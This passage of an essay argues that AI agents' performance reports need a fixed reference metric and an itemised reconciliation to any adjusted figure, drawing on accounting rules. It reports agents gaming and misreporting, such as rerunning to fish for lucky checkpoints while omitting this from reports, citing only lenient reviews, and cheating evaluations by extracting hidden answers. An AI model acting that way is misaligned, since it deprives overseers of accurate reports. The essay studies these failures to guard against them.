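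An agent may also substitute a metric by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, among other errors, a paper that described a figure as a relative error, though the value in the files may have been an absolute error. The duty to reconcile would expose such a mistake even if the agent were unaware of it, because a harness that computed the relative error would produce a different number.

Burying a bad result is harder to define, because the result does appear somewhere in the report. Fable 5's passing mention of its reruns is a fair example. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 preprint, provides a different sort of example. Its researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that both agent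 papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One reviewer thought the prose was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done and found. The other could not quickly separate what was important from the noise. These agents were hardly boasting, but they seem to have buried their results under qualifications, which leaves an overseer with limited time about as badly off as boasting would.

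A rule on prominence would help when the bad result is the reference metric itself, since the agent would have to put that figure where people look. It would not help with the broken login screen unless the overseer had thought to include damage to other parts of the software in the standard. Some omissions are not numerical. Both write-ups in InnovationEval described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on, even where the agents' own reasoning showed that they had relied on it. A reconciliation of figures cannot show that work presented as novel was already published. For omissions of that kind, the overseer would have to rely on the general requirement that the report as a whole must not mislead, which takes case-by-case judgment.

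The agents in the July case studies had several AI tools review their drafts. They gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early versions, and cited it in their final reports. A rule requiring every review score would have exposed this selection, and one requiring just the average would still have made the reviews look less favorable.

### Reports that do not flatter the agent

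Agents don't always use their discretion in their own favour. The largest piece of evidence of this is a study of 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks in human-run laboratories, each typically leading one study through to publication. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that agents in some groups commonly retracted mistaken claims publicly before publication, and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. One agent withdrew its own headline result and said the correction should not wait. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on how well their claims fitted their evidence.

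This is impressive, and it counts against any assumption that agents overclaim by nature. But a comparison of finished papers can't detect a number copied from the wrong run, because the paper reads the same either way. The same study found that when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the experimental code, and that running the code caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. The agents that made public corrections were also exchanging critiques, scripts and protocols with other agents, so they were under more scrutiny than most agents are.

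Some agents also handle noise well without being told to. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran about 100 trials in which models competed to speed up the training of a language model. It gave the models an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of the trials, the model measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate. In 42, it went on to find another source of noise that the company had deliberately not mentioned. These trials were concentrated at the top of the results table. An agent that measures the noise can presumably tell a lucky run from a better method, so the selection in InnovationEval need not come from a lack of ability.

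Selective reporting was also uncommon in the judgments that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed. Papers failed that check only 5% of the time, and failed the check for honesty about baselines 8% of the time. Perhaps agents are less tempted when writing an open-ended paper than in a task like InnovationEval, where they have a definite score to beat. A judge reading the finished work may also miss selective reporting that would be obvious in a transcript.

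The agents also differed widely. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most recent model in the comparison, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and had no failures on the match between code and paper. Six of the nine agents passed the integrity check on none of their papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a possible source of bias, but the second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, from a rival company, also found OpenAI's papers the cleanest. If this holds elsewhere, misattribution may become rarer as models improve. The same may not be true of selection, since Sol came second on the integrity check and still left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up.

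### Error or intent

An agent may produce the same false figure whether it misreports on purpose or loses track of its results. To show intent, a study needs some sign that the agent recognised the figure as misleading before using it, and most of this evidence contains no such sign.

InnovationEval comes closest. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model in training. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour, though in a person it would look damning. An agent that writes its plan in a log the overseer can read is not hiding it well. But the report, which is what most overseers would read, did not mention what the agents had recognised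 about the reruns.

The numbers in *Beyond fabrication* are much weaker evidence about intent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the errors look like reporting that has become disconnected from the record, and they compare them with the mostly inadvertent statistical errors in human research. One could test this by counting how many of the 47 misattributed numbers made the agent look better, since careless copying should produce embarrassing errors about as often as flattering ones. Some of the errors they list have an obvious appeal, such as crediting the baseline's score to the new method, and others have none, such as reporting a configuration value as a result, but a handful of examples can't settle the question.

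*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which scored 119 existing agent runs, provides better evidence of honest error. Its results for one task, training a small language model faster, cover 310 experiments. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements actually beat the best result so far. The agents built later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements, compared with 20% of the results they read as no improvement. An agent that knew a success was due to luck would have little reason to build on it, so most of these agents probably believed the improvements were real.

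The pattern does not hold on the other task, designing computer hardware. The agents built on 52% of the results they judged to be improvements and 60% of those they judged to be failures. Only 29% of the supposed improvements were real improvements, and so were 20% of the supposed failures. The agents' verdicts were so loosely connected to the facts that it is difficult to infer either belief or deception from them.

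Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, also lean toward error as the explanation. They gave eight combinations of model and harness 100 research tasks each and sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 patterns. The same patterns recurred in all eight combinations. They attribute the failures to agents not reliably checking what they produced against what they found, or revising it when it fails to hold up. That would explain, without any motive, why a report describes a method that the logs show the agent never ran. This is still an interpretation of behaviour, and they are less certain of their labels for this kind of thinking failure than of the rest.

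Many of these failures leave no trace in the report. On 50 runs that human experts had labelled, an AI judge that saw only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5% of the failures the experts had found. A judge that could also open the files and run the code found 80.7%, though it also had more detailed instructions. The average run was 92 steps long, so an overseer who sees only the final report has less to go on than either judge.

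An agent's intent matters less for the duty to reconcile figures than for the remedy. A requirement to show the mean of all runs would remove a lucky gain whatever the agent intended. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from their result files instead of retyping them. This should prevent most copying errors, but it would not have stopped Fable 5 from choosing its best checkpoints, because those scores were already in the files.

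## The reference metric and who should define it

Reporting the mean of 20 runs removes a lucky gain only because someone other than the agent chose the mean. Agents have no equivalent of GAAP, the accounting standards that companies report under, so somebody has to write one for them.

A measure can serve as a reference metric if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone other than the reporter sets it.
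2. That person fixes it before anyone sees the results.
3. Whoever computes it does so the same way each time.
4. It is close enough to what the overseer cares about that a better figure usually means better work.

The repair agent's "80% of actionable faults" fails the first condition because the agent decided which faults were actionable, and it fails the second if the agent decided this after starting work. "Share of all 200 faults repaired, where a repair counts once the software passes its tests" meets all four conditions. The number of lines of code the agent changed would meet only the first three, and it would be useless because it doesn't measure how many faults were repaired.

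Meeting one of the last two conditions makes the other harder to meet. Weighting each fault by how much trouble it caused customers would bring the figure closer to what the overseer wants, but two people would choose different weights, and the same person might choose differently next month. A crude count is usually the better reference metric, because a reconciliation can add detail to a figure that is measured consistently but can do little with one whose basis keeps changing.

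### Goals, targets and baselines

The overseer wants software that works, but an agent can repair 120 faults while breaking the login screen. The reference metric is therefore fairly limited evidence of whether the software works.

The reference metric need not be a target. Regulation G makes a company show its net income but doesn't require the company to maximize it, and management may sensibly accept a lower figure in a year when it closes a factory. If a developer trains an agent to raise the reference metric, the agent gains an incentive to manipulate it.

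A baseline is another system's result on the same metric. If last month's agent repaired 100 of the 200 faults, the baseline is 100, and the overseer needs the reference metric to compare it with the current agent's 120. Some metrics have a built-in baseline, such as average human performance. This is fine as long as nobody changes the baseline between reports.

### Tasks with a count, a disputed count and no count

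Even for a natural count such as tasks solved, the definition of the metric has to state the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, gives results for SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. All four numbers are shares of tasks solved, but a reader can't convert between the single-attempt and four-attempt figures. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96%, within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks.

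A count can also be precise and still miss what matters. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 2 people in 1,000 have a melanoma:

| System | Melanomas found (of 2) | Healthy people flagged (of 998) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
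| Flags 22 people | 2 | 20 | 98.0% |

Ranking by accuracy puts the useless system first, because a missed cancer and a false alarm count equally. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric is partly a value judgement about which errors matter. Statistical skill alone won't settle that choice, so it matters who makes it.

Research quality has no natural count, and competent people disagree about it. An overseer could still set a list of conditions before work starts, as the scientists in *Into the Unknown* did, and count how many a paper meets. It is hard to compute that count consistently because someone must judge each condition, and two AI judges can disagree about the same paper, as they did in *Beyond fabrication*. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries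 and the European Union, recommends validating AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. An overseer could then see that a paper met 7 of 10 conditions and that the judges agreed on 8 of the 10, which would show roughly how far to trust the count.

Advice doesn't suit a reference metric. If an overseer asks whether to renew an office lease, the answer contains no successes to count, and any number attached to it would have little to do with whether the advice was good. The guide warns that automated grading can steer evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily. Requiring a metric for advice would be worse than having none, because it would give an arbitrary number official standing. The company rule exempts subscriber counts, and a rule for agents could similarly exempt advice while keeping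 the general ban on misleading reports.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep that exemption narrow. It describes an agent that analyses product experiments at Meta, where its reports must follow a template and every table must come from code. When the agent was connected to a question-and-answer forum, with no template and no results to cite, an AI judge rated its answers correct noticeably less often. The paper attributes the drop to the missing constraints but doesn't give its size, and the forum questions may also have been harder. An agent that advises on a lease can still report a count for the parts of the job that have one, such as how many of the 12 comparable buildings on the overseer's list it priced.

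### One model, two scores

The choice of harness can change a score more than the repair agent's choice of denominator did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from September 2026, gives one model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that builds tests of AI, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The scoring compares the number of actions the model takes with the median for people who completed the same level. An evaluator, not the AI, reported both scores, so the case isn't evidence about the honesty of agents. It does show how much a result can depend on details, such as the harness, that the test's name doesn't specify.

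Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. That harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

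OpenAI had been arguing for those features since July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the changed settings in its products and recommends them to anyone comparing models.

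OpenAI has a point about the fourth condition. Someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's products will learn more from a test that resembles those products. But the Standard harness does better on the first and third conditions, because OpenAI did not design it and every competitor faces the same interface. That makes 62.7% the better reference metric and 99.9% a legitimate adjusted figure. The International Network's guide draws a similar line. It wants evaluators always to score outputs the same way, but lets them vary how a model generates its outputs if the purpose is to find out what it can do at its best. (The guide leaves tests of agents out of its scope, although it adds that many of its practices apply to them.)

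Naming the harness isn't enough to determine the score. Both scores are the best of six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, and the best setting differed between the two harnesses. Switching harnesses changed the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 45.1 points at high effort. With the Standard harness alone, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting, so a metric defined as "ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness" would let a reporter choose between scores as much as 45 points apart.

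OpenAI's announcement shows what happens when nobody has to report the standard figure. Its table lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol. A footnote explains that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but the table omits Astra's Standard score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, an enormous gain that OpenAI could have reported on its own. A company that announced its profit this way would be in trouble, because a reconciliation has to give the size of the difference, and the footnote gives only the reason for it.

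ARC Prize has promised to report both scores from now on, with labels, but most AI results have no second score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one record that traces every score to the exact subset of tasks and scoring rule behind it. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5%. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Evaluation Cards show these gaps but don't require anyone to fill them, and they carry no pass or fail grades. They could hold a reference metric, but somebody else would have to define it and require its use.

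### Who should set the metric

Five candidates could do the job. The entries for speed are rough guesses.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | Knows the task and the cost of failure | Wants its own project to succeed | Hours |
| AI developer | Knows the model and its harness | Sells the model | Days |
| Independent standards body | Knows measurement, but not the particular task | Depends on who funds it | Months to years |
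| Regulator | Knows the public risks, but not the particular task | Mostly political | Years |
| The agent | Knows the run in the most detail | Is the reporter | Seconds |

The agent is the easiest candidate to rule out, since a metric it sets for itself fails the first condition. Asking the agent to propose a metric before it starts can still be useful, because it may notice that a task has no sensible denominator. The overseer then has to approve or change the proposal.

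Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. OpenAI spotted a real weakness in ARC Prize's harness because it knew how its models were trained to use memory. But developers also disclose the least about their own tests. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairings of model and benchmark that had results from both the developer and an outsider, and checked how many of the basic settings each side had disclosed. Outsiders disclosed only 16.6% on average, and developers disclosed none.

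European law mostly leaves the choice of metric to the developer. Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. The melanoma app would probably fall under Annex I because it is a medical device.

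The Act does not specify which metric to declare. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, "accuracy" here means roughly how well a system does the job it was designed for. The developer chooses the metrics, justifies them in the technical documentation and, in most cases, assesses its own compliance. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on how to select and validate metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to developers, because these bodies usually avoid questions of value and AI systems have such varied uses.

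Article 15 therefore requires makers to disclose a metric but, unlike the company rule, does not require them all to disclose the same one. Two makers of melanoma apps could both comply while declaring figures that no hospital could compare. The Act also requires a declaration only about the system as a whole, not about each piece of work it does. Still, it is understandable that the legislators did not name a single metric, since the Act covers uses as different as marking exams and detecting skin cancer.

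An independent body would resemble the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes GAAP. The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar body for tests of general-purpose models in the EU, in which vetted independent researchers would write standards and keep them up to date. It warns that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes this fast. GAAP also changes slowly, but this is less of a problem in accounting because new kinds of company appear less often than new kinds of AI model.

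A small body like ARC Prize can act quickly. It published results with a second harness within weeks of OpenAI's complaint. But it also takes donations from AI labs whose models it scores, which is an obvious weakness. It tries to limit this problem through its testing policy, under which it discloses every donor, has staff and board members with an interest in a lab recuse themselves from decisions about that lab's results, and submits its methods to a panel of three outside academics. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. The cap may be out of date, but a standard setter should explain any departure from its own written rules.

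The job is probably best divided between a standards body and the deploying organisation. The standards body could set the rules that hardly vary between tasks, such as keeping everything assigned to the agent in the denominator and reporting the number of attempts and the settings. The deploying organisation would decide what counts as success on its own task, because only it knows how serious a missed fault would be. The developer could argue for a different figure and report it as an adjusted one. A regulator need only make the arrangement compulsory where the stakes justify it. For the repair agent, the standards body would require the rate to cover all 200 assigned tasks, and the deploying organisation would define success as a repair that passes its tests.

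The deploying organisation is poorly placed to define the metric, because the manager who paid for the agent may want good news as much as the agent's developer does. If possible, someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result should define it. Settling the metric early also helps.

### Fixing the metric before the results

Meta's agent is a good example of why. It helps staff with A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares their behavior. The language model selects which analyses to run, but ordinary code computes every number, and the software can issue a formal report only if each table and figure can be traced to that code. This should prevent most of the invented and misattributed numbers found in other agents' papers.

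It did not prevent selection. Daley and colleagues found that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, or searching through analyses until one looks statistically significant, for instance by removing readings from unfavourable days. Often the experimenters pushed for this. One asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period, and another wanted valid reasons for dropping a date whose removal would make the result significant. The agent sometimes complied with such requests, and the numbers it returned could still be accurate.

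Suppose a change to a product has no effect, and an experimenter checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analysts' time used to limit how many measures anyone checked, but the agent answers in seconds. Meta now audits finished sessions for this kind of search. People may look anywhere when debugging, but Daley and colleagues argue that the decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began. They don't say how often the agent gave such advice, so the size of the problem is unknown.

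The same principle applies to the data. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and to take the final score from another set they have not looked at. It calls ignoring this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guide also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the method and objectives before collecting data. In the *Evaluation Cards* record, the field for a link to a preregistration was empty for every benchmark. The software may have missed some preregistrations, but the practice is clearly not routine.

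Medicine has tried specifying outcomes in advance on a large scale. Several jurisdictions, including the United States, require researchers to register a clinical trial and its outcomes before it begins. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the reported outcomes with the prespecified ones in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, which are the main ones a trial is designed to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers did not declare as new.

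All five journals endorsed guidelines that permit a change of outcome if the paper declares and explains the change, and Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct. Trial researchers declared only about one in seven of their new outcomes. The audit did not examine motives, so this doesn't prove they were choosing flattering ones, but an earlier review cited in the paper found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials for which anyone had checked.

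These were human researchers more than a decade ago, and a rule for agents might work better or worse. Still, the audit suggests that writing the metric down is not enough. Someone also has to compare the report with what was written, which took between one and seven hours per trial. With an agent, the harness could store the metric with a time stamp before the work starts and make the comparison automatically.

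### When the metric turns out to be wrong

Several journals were unimpressed by the audit. One of them, quoted in *COMPare*, replied that in its long experience "pre-specified outcomes or analytic methods can be suboptimal or wrong". This is true, and it applies to AI benchmarks as well. OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes a test on 20 recent software vulnerabilities in which Sol scored 5.5%. According to a footnote, the score was low because the benchmark had a limit of 300 turns, which customers would not face, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The footnote adds that a score of 100% may be impossible, because some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable under the test's conditions. OpenAI kept the official 5.5% in the table and gave the 11.5% in the footnote with the reason for the difference, which is close to what the duty to reconcile would require.

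Sound metrics also become less useful over time. Test questions leak into training data, as Paskov and colleagues note, and scores then rise without any gain in ability. ARC Prize keeps its main test set off the public web and makes companies agree not to retain it, but accepts that some of it may leak each time it sends the tasks to an outside model. Its main remedy is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. A test can also become too easy. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so that version of ARC-AGI-3 can no longer distinguish between strong models, though the Standard version still can.

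Someone must therefore be able to revise the metric, and it should be whoever set it. The reporter should be free to object and to publish an alternative, as OpenAI did in July, but not to replace the metric. ARC Prize's response is a decent model for whoever sets the metric, since it kept the old measure, added the new one and labelled both. A revision should normally apply only to later reports and carry a version number, so that nobody mistakes a change in the metric for a change in the agent. Reporting the old and new versions together for a while also helps.

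If the old metric is badly broken, the overseer can correct it in the current report rather than wait for the next one, provided the correction is declared. Goldacre and colleagues followed this rule in their own study. They added two outcomes after the fact and disclosed this in their paper.

Suppose the repair agent finds that 12 of the tests it failed reject correct repairs. It should still report 120 of 200, but it may add a line showing that the figure would be 132 if the overseer accepts its complaint. The person who set the metric then examines the 12 tests and, if the agent is right, corrects them for the next batch. Because the agent has a motive to look for faulty tests only among those it failed, that person should also examine some of the 120 it passed.

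## The reconciliation from the standard figure to the preferred one

When the repair agent adds a line that takes its count from 120 to 132, it has written a reconciliation with one step. Most reconciliations need several steps, but they all have the same form:

adjusted figure = reference metric + sum of the itemised adjustments

The listed items must add up exactly to the difference between the standard figure and the preferred one. If they add up to 17 points of a 20-point difference, the agent hasn't finished, however good its reasons for the 17. Each item also needs a reason and a pointer to the supporting record. For the 12 disputed tests, that record would be a list of the tests and the output of each one.

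Companies follow a similar standard. According to Deloitte's *Reconciliation Requirement*, the list should start from the GAAP figure, and each adjustment needs its own amount and label. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff answers revised in December 2022, adds that a company should show tax on a separate line instead of presenting its adjustments "net of tax". A company doesn't have to publish the records behind the amounts, but an overseer usually has the agent's log already, so the agent can easily cite the log entries behind each amount.

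Anyone who sees both figures can work out the total difference by subtraction. In *Do we really know what we think we know about investors’ reliance*, Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2025) point out that any two of GAAP earnings, adjusted earnings and total exclusions give the third. The reconciliation adds a breakdown of the total difference, though an incomplete reconciliation can leave much of that difference unexplained.

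In October 2001, for instance, Allscripts Healthcare Solutions, which sold software to physicians, reported a quarterly net loss of $351.9 million and a "pro forma" loss of $11.8 million. It named two large charges that it had excluded, $8.6 million and $355.0 million. Those add up to $363.6 million, but the two losses differ by only $340.1 million. The company had also excluded some amortisation and netted off the tax effect, but its explanation gave neither amount, so a reader couldn't tell how large each was.

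The Allscripts announcement is one of the examples in Zhang and Zheng's *The valuation impact of reconciling pro forma earnings to GAAP earnings*, a study from universities in Singapore and Hong Kong. It scores how well companies explained their adjusted earnings before the 2003 rule required them to:

| Score | What the announcement gives | Share of 2,934 announcements, 1998–2001 |
|---|---|---|
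| 0 | Nothing about the difference | under 1% |
| 1 | Names of the excluded items | 18% |
| 2 | Names and amounts | 32% |
| 3 | Full income statements on both bases | 40% |
| 4 | A reconciliation table | 9% |

An explanation in words scores 1 because a reader learns that a company left out share options, goodwill and marketing costs, but not whether one of the three accounts for nearly all of the difference. OpenAI's footnote about the harness behind Astra's 99.9% has the same weakness. A full log contains all the amounts, but the overseer has to find them and add them up, which is the work the report was supposed to save.

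### Whether complete reconciliations helped investors

Zhang and Zheng tested whether better reconciliations stopped investors from overvaluing companies with flattering adjusted profits. They ranked companies each month by excluded expenses relative to assets. They calculated the return from buying shares in the companies that excluded least, selling short those that excluded most, and holding both positions for a year. This strategy should earn more than the normal reward for risk only if the exclusions had misled investors at first, because shares in the heavy excluders would then do badly later.

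Zhang and Zheng split the announcements into halves by the quality of their explanations, after allowing for company size, industry, the number of adjustments and other things that predict quality. Before the rule, the strategy earned about 1% a month in the worse half, but they found no significant return in the better half.

They also followed the same companies before and after the rule. For 144 companies whose scores rose from 2 or below to 3 or 4, the strategy earned 1.8% a month before the rule, and the return fell significantly afterwards. For 51 companies that scored 3 or 4 all along, they found no mispricing in either period.

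This evidence is fairly good but has some weaknesses. The difference between the two groups' changes has a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and with only 51 companies in one group, a modest effect could easily go undetected. Companies also chose how much to explain before 2003, and those that explained more may have differed in ways the controls don't capture. About 63% of the early announcements came from high-tech companies around the time of the internet bubble, though leaving out 2001 did not change the first result. Zhang and Zheng also checked whether companies had simply started excluding more defensible items, and found no sign of it.

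A score of 2 corresponds roughly to a partial explanation and a score of 3 to a complete one. If the result holds, it supports requiring the reconciling amounts to add up to the full difference between the two figures, and it suggests that listing only some of them is a poor substitute.

Whether this holds for agents can only be inferred. Zhang and Zheng note that a reconciliation would add nothing if investors could get the same information from the income statement. An overseer with no time to read a log is in a worse position than an investor with an income statement, so a reconciliation might help the overseer more. But a share price reflects the judgement of many traders, some of whom will catch what others miss, while an overseer may be reading alone. Experiments on individual readers are a better guide to that situation.

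### Why rates are harder than profits

Profit is a sum of money, so adding back a $30 million factory closure increases it by $30 million whether that is the first step or the last. Agents mostly report rates, and how much a step changes a rate can depend on the order of the steps.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 50, partly solves 10 and fails 40, so the reference metric is 50%. The agent then sets aside 20 tasks as broken and counts partial solutions as passes:

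| | Passed | Partly solved | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 45 | 6 | 29 | 80 |
| Set aside as broken | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

Its adjusted figure is (45 + 6)/80, or 63.75%, which is 13.75 points above the reference metric. How much of the difference comes from setting tasks aside, and how much from partial credit?

If the agent sets tasks aside first, the rate rises from 50% to 56.25% (45/80), and partial credit then raises it to 63.75%. If the agent gives partial credit first, the rate rises from 50% to 60%, and setting tasks aside then raises it to 63.75%.

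| Order | Setting tasks aside | Partial credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks set aside first | +6.25 | +7.50 | +13.75 |
| Partial credit first | +3.75 | +10.00 | +13.75 |
| Average of the two | +5.00 | +8.75 | +13.75 |

Both orders satisfy the identity, and every number is correct. They differ because the size of each adjustment depends on whether the other has already been made. Applied first, partial credit adds 10 tasks out of 100. Removing 20 tasks first leaves only 6 partial solutions, but each counts for one eightieth of the total instead of one hundredth.

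The order of the adjustments affects how large each one looks, even when they don't overlap. The repair agent went from 60% to 75% by leaving out the 40 cases with a failed environment, and then to 80% by leaving out the 10 vague reports, so the vague reports appear to account for 5 points. If it leaves out the vague reports first, they account for 3.2 points and the failed environment for 16.8. An agent that expects questions about one of its exclusions can therefore make that exclusion look smaller by moving it up the list.

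The simplest remedy is to prescribe the order of the steps. Whoever sets the reference metric could require, for example, that exclusions come before any change in scoring. The choice is arbitrary, but it takes the decision away from the agent and makes this week's report comparable with last week's. It also leaves a real rate after every step, which anyone can check by going to the task list and counting 45 passes out of 80.

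The other remedy is to average over every possible order, as in the last row of the table. This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of cooperation among several players. With n adjustments, the share of adjustment i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ (rate just after adding i − rate just before adding i)

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The shares always add up to the total difference, and the agent has no order to choose. The calculation is easier than it looks, because many orders pass through the same intermediate rates. Ten adjustments can come in 3,628,800 orders, but they produce only 1,024 different rates, which a computer can work out almost at once.

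The Shapley value also has drawbacks. An overseer can't find the "5.00 points" by counting tasks, so they have to trust the software or redo the whole calculation. The agent can also still shift the results slightly by splitting one exclusion into two. If it divided its 20 broken tasks into two groups of 10, with two partial solutions in each, the share attributed to partial credit would rise from 8.75 to 8.80 points. That change hardly matters here, but the effect could matter more with larger adjustments.

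Accountants faced a similar problem with earnings per share, which is also a ratio. Deloitte explains that a company must reconcile both the numerator and the denominator of an adjusted per-share figure, unless the denominator is already the standard diluted share count. The SEC's staff expect a company that publishes an adjusted ratio to show the standard ratio at least as prominently.

For agents, the best arrangement is probably a prescribed order together with the small table of counts. The order gives the overseer a short list to read, and the table lets anyone recompute the result in another order. Unlike either list, the table also shows that the agent passed 5 of the 20 tasks it called broken, so the overseer may want to know what was broken about those 5.

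### One scoring choice, three results

Sometimes a single adjustment matters more than everything else in the report. This happened in June when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

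Sol cheated a lot. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness, and the result depended on what it did with those attempts:

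| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Discarding the doubtful attempts multiplied the result by six, even though it seems like the neutral option. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval became so wide.

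The natural reference figure is 11.3 hours because it follows METR's standard rule. A reconciliation to the second figure would contain one line, "cheating attempts discarded, +59.7 hours". That line explains the whole difference, but giving it to a tenth of an hour is absurdly precise when the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. When the figures are estimates, the reconciliation should also state their uncertainty.

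It also can't list what nobody noticed. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success in all three rows.

METR published all three figures and said which one followed its standard method, but considered none of them a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. An overseer whose figures differ by a factor of more than 20 should likewise look for other evidence.

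### Why allow an adjusted figure at all

If adjusted figures need this much supervision, the overseer could forbid them. A ban would be easy to enforce, and it is more appealing to impose on agents than on companies, because an agent can produce a dozen adjusted figures in the time it takes the overseer to read one.

The best argument against a ban is that the adjusted figure is often more informative than the standard one. Accounting researchers commonly test this by measuring persistence, which is how closely a quarter's figure tracks later operating performance. If managers exclude only one-off items, adjusted earnings should be persistent and the exclusions should not. Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade Later*, found that adjusted earnings were 4.4 to 9.4 times as persistent as the exclusions in the most recent decade of their data, which runs to 2023. If the SEC banned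 the adjusted figure, people forecasting a company's profits would lose useful information.

However, the same paper also reports that the persistence of exclusions more than doubled compared with 2003–2012, so companies are leaving out more of what will matter later. Managers now exclude recurring items from 88.6% of their adjusted earnings figures. In a smaller sample that Ashby and colleagues collected by hand, the largest exclusions used to be mostly irregular items such as litigation settlements, but they now also include pay in shares and the amortisation of purchased assets. Exclusions became less persistent after the SEC's staff began a campaign of comment letters in 2016, but their persistence later returned to nearly its old level.

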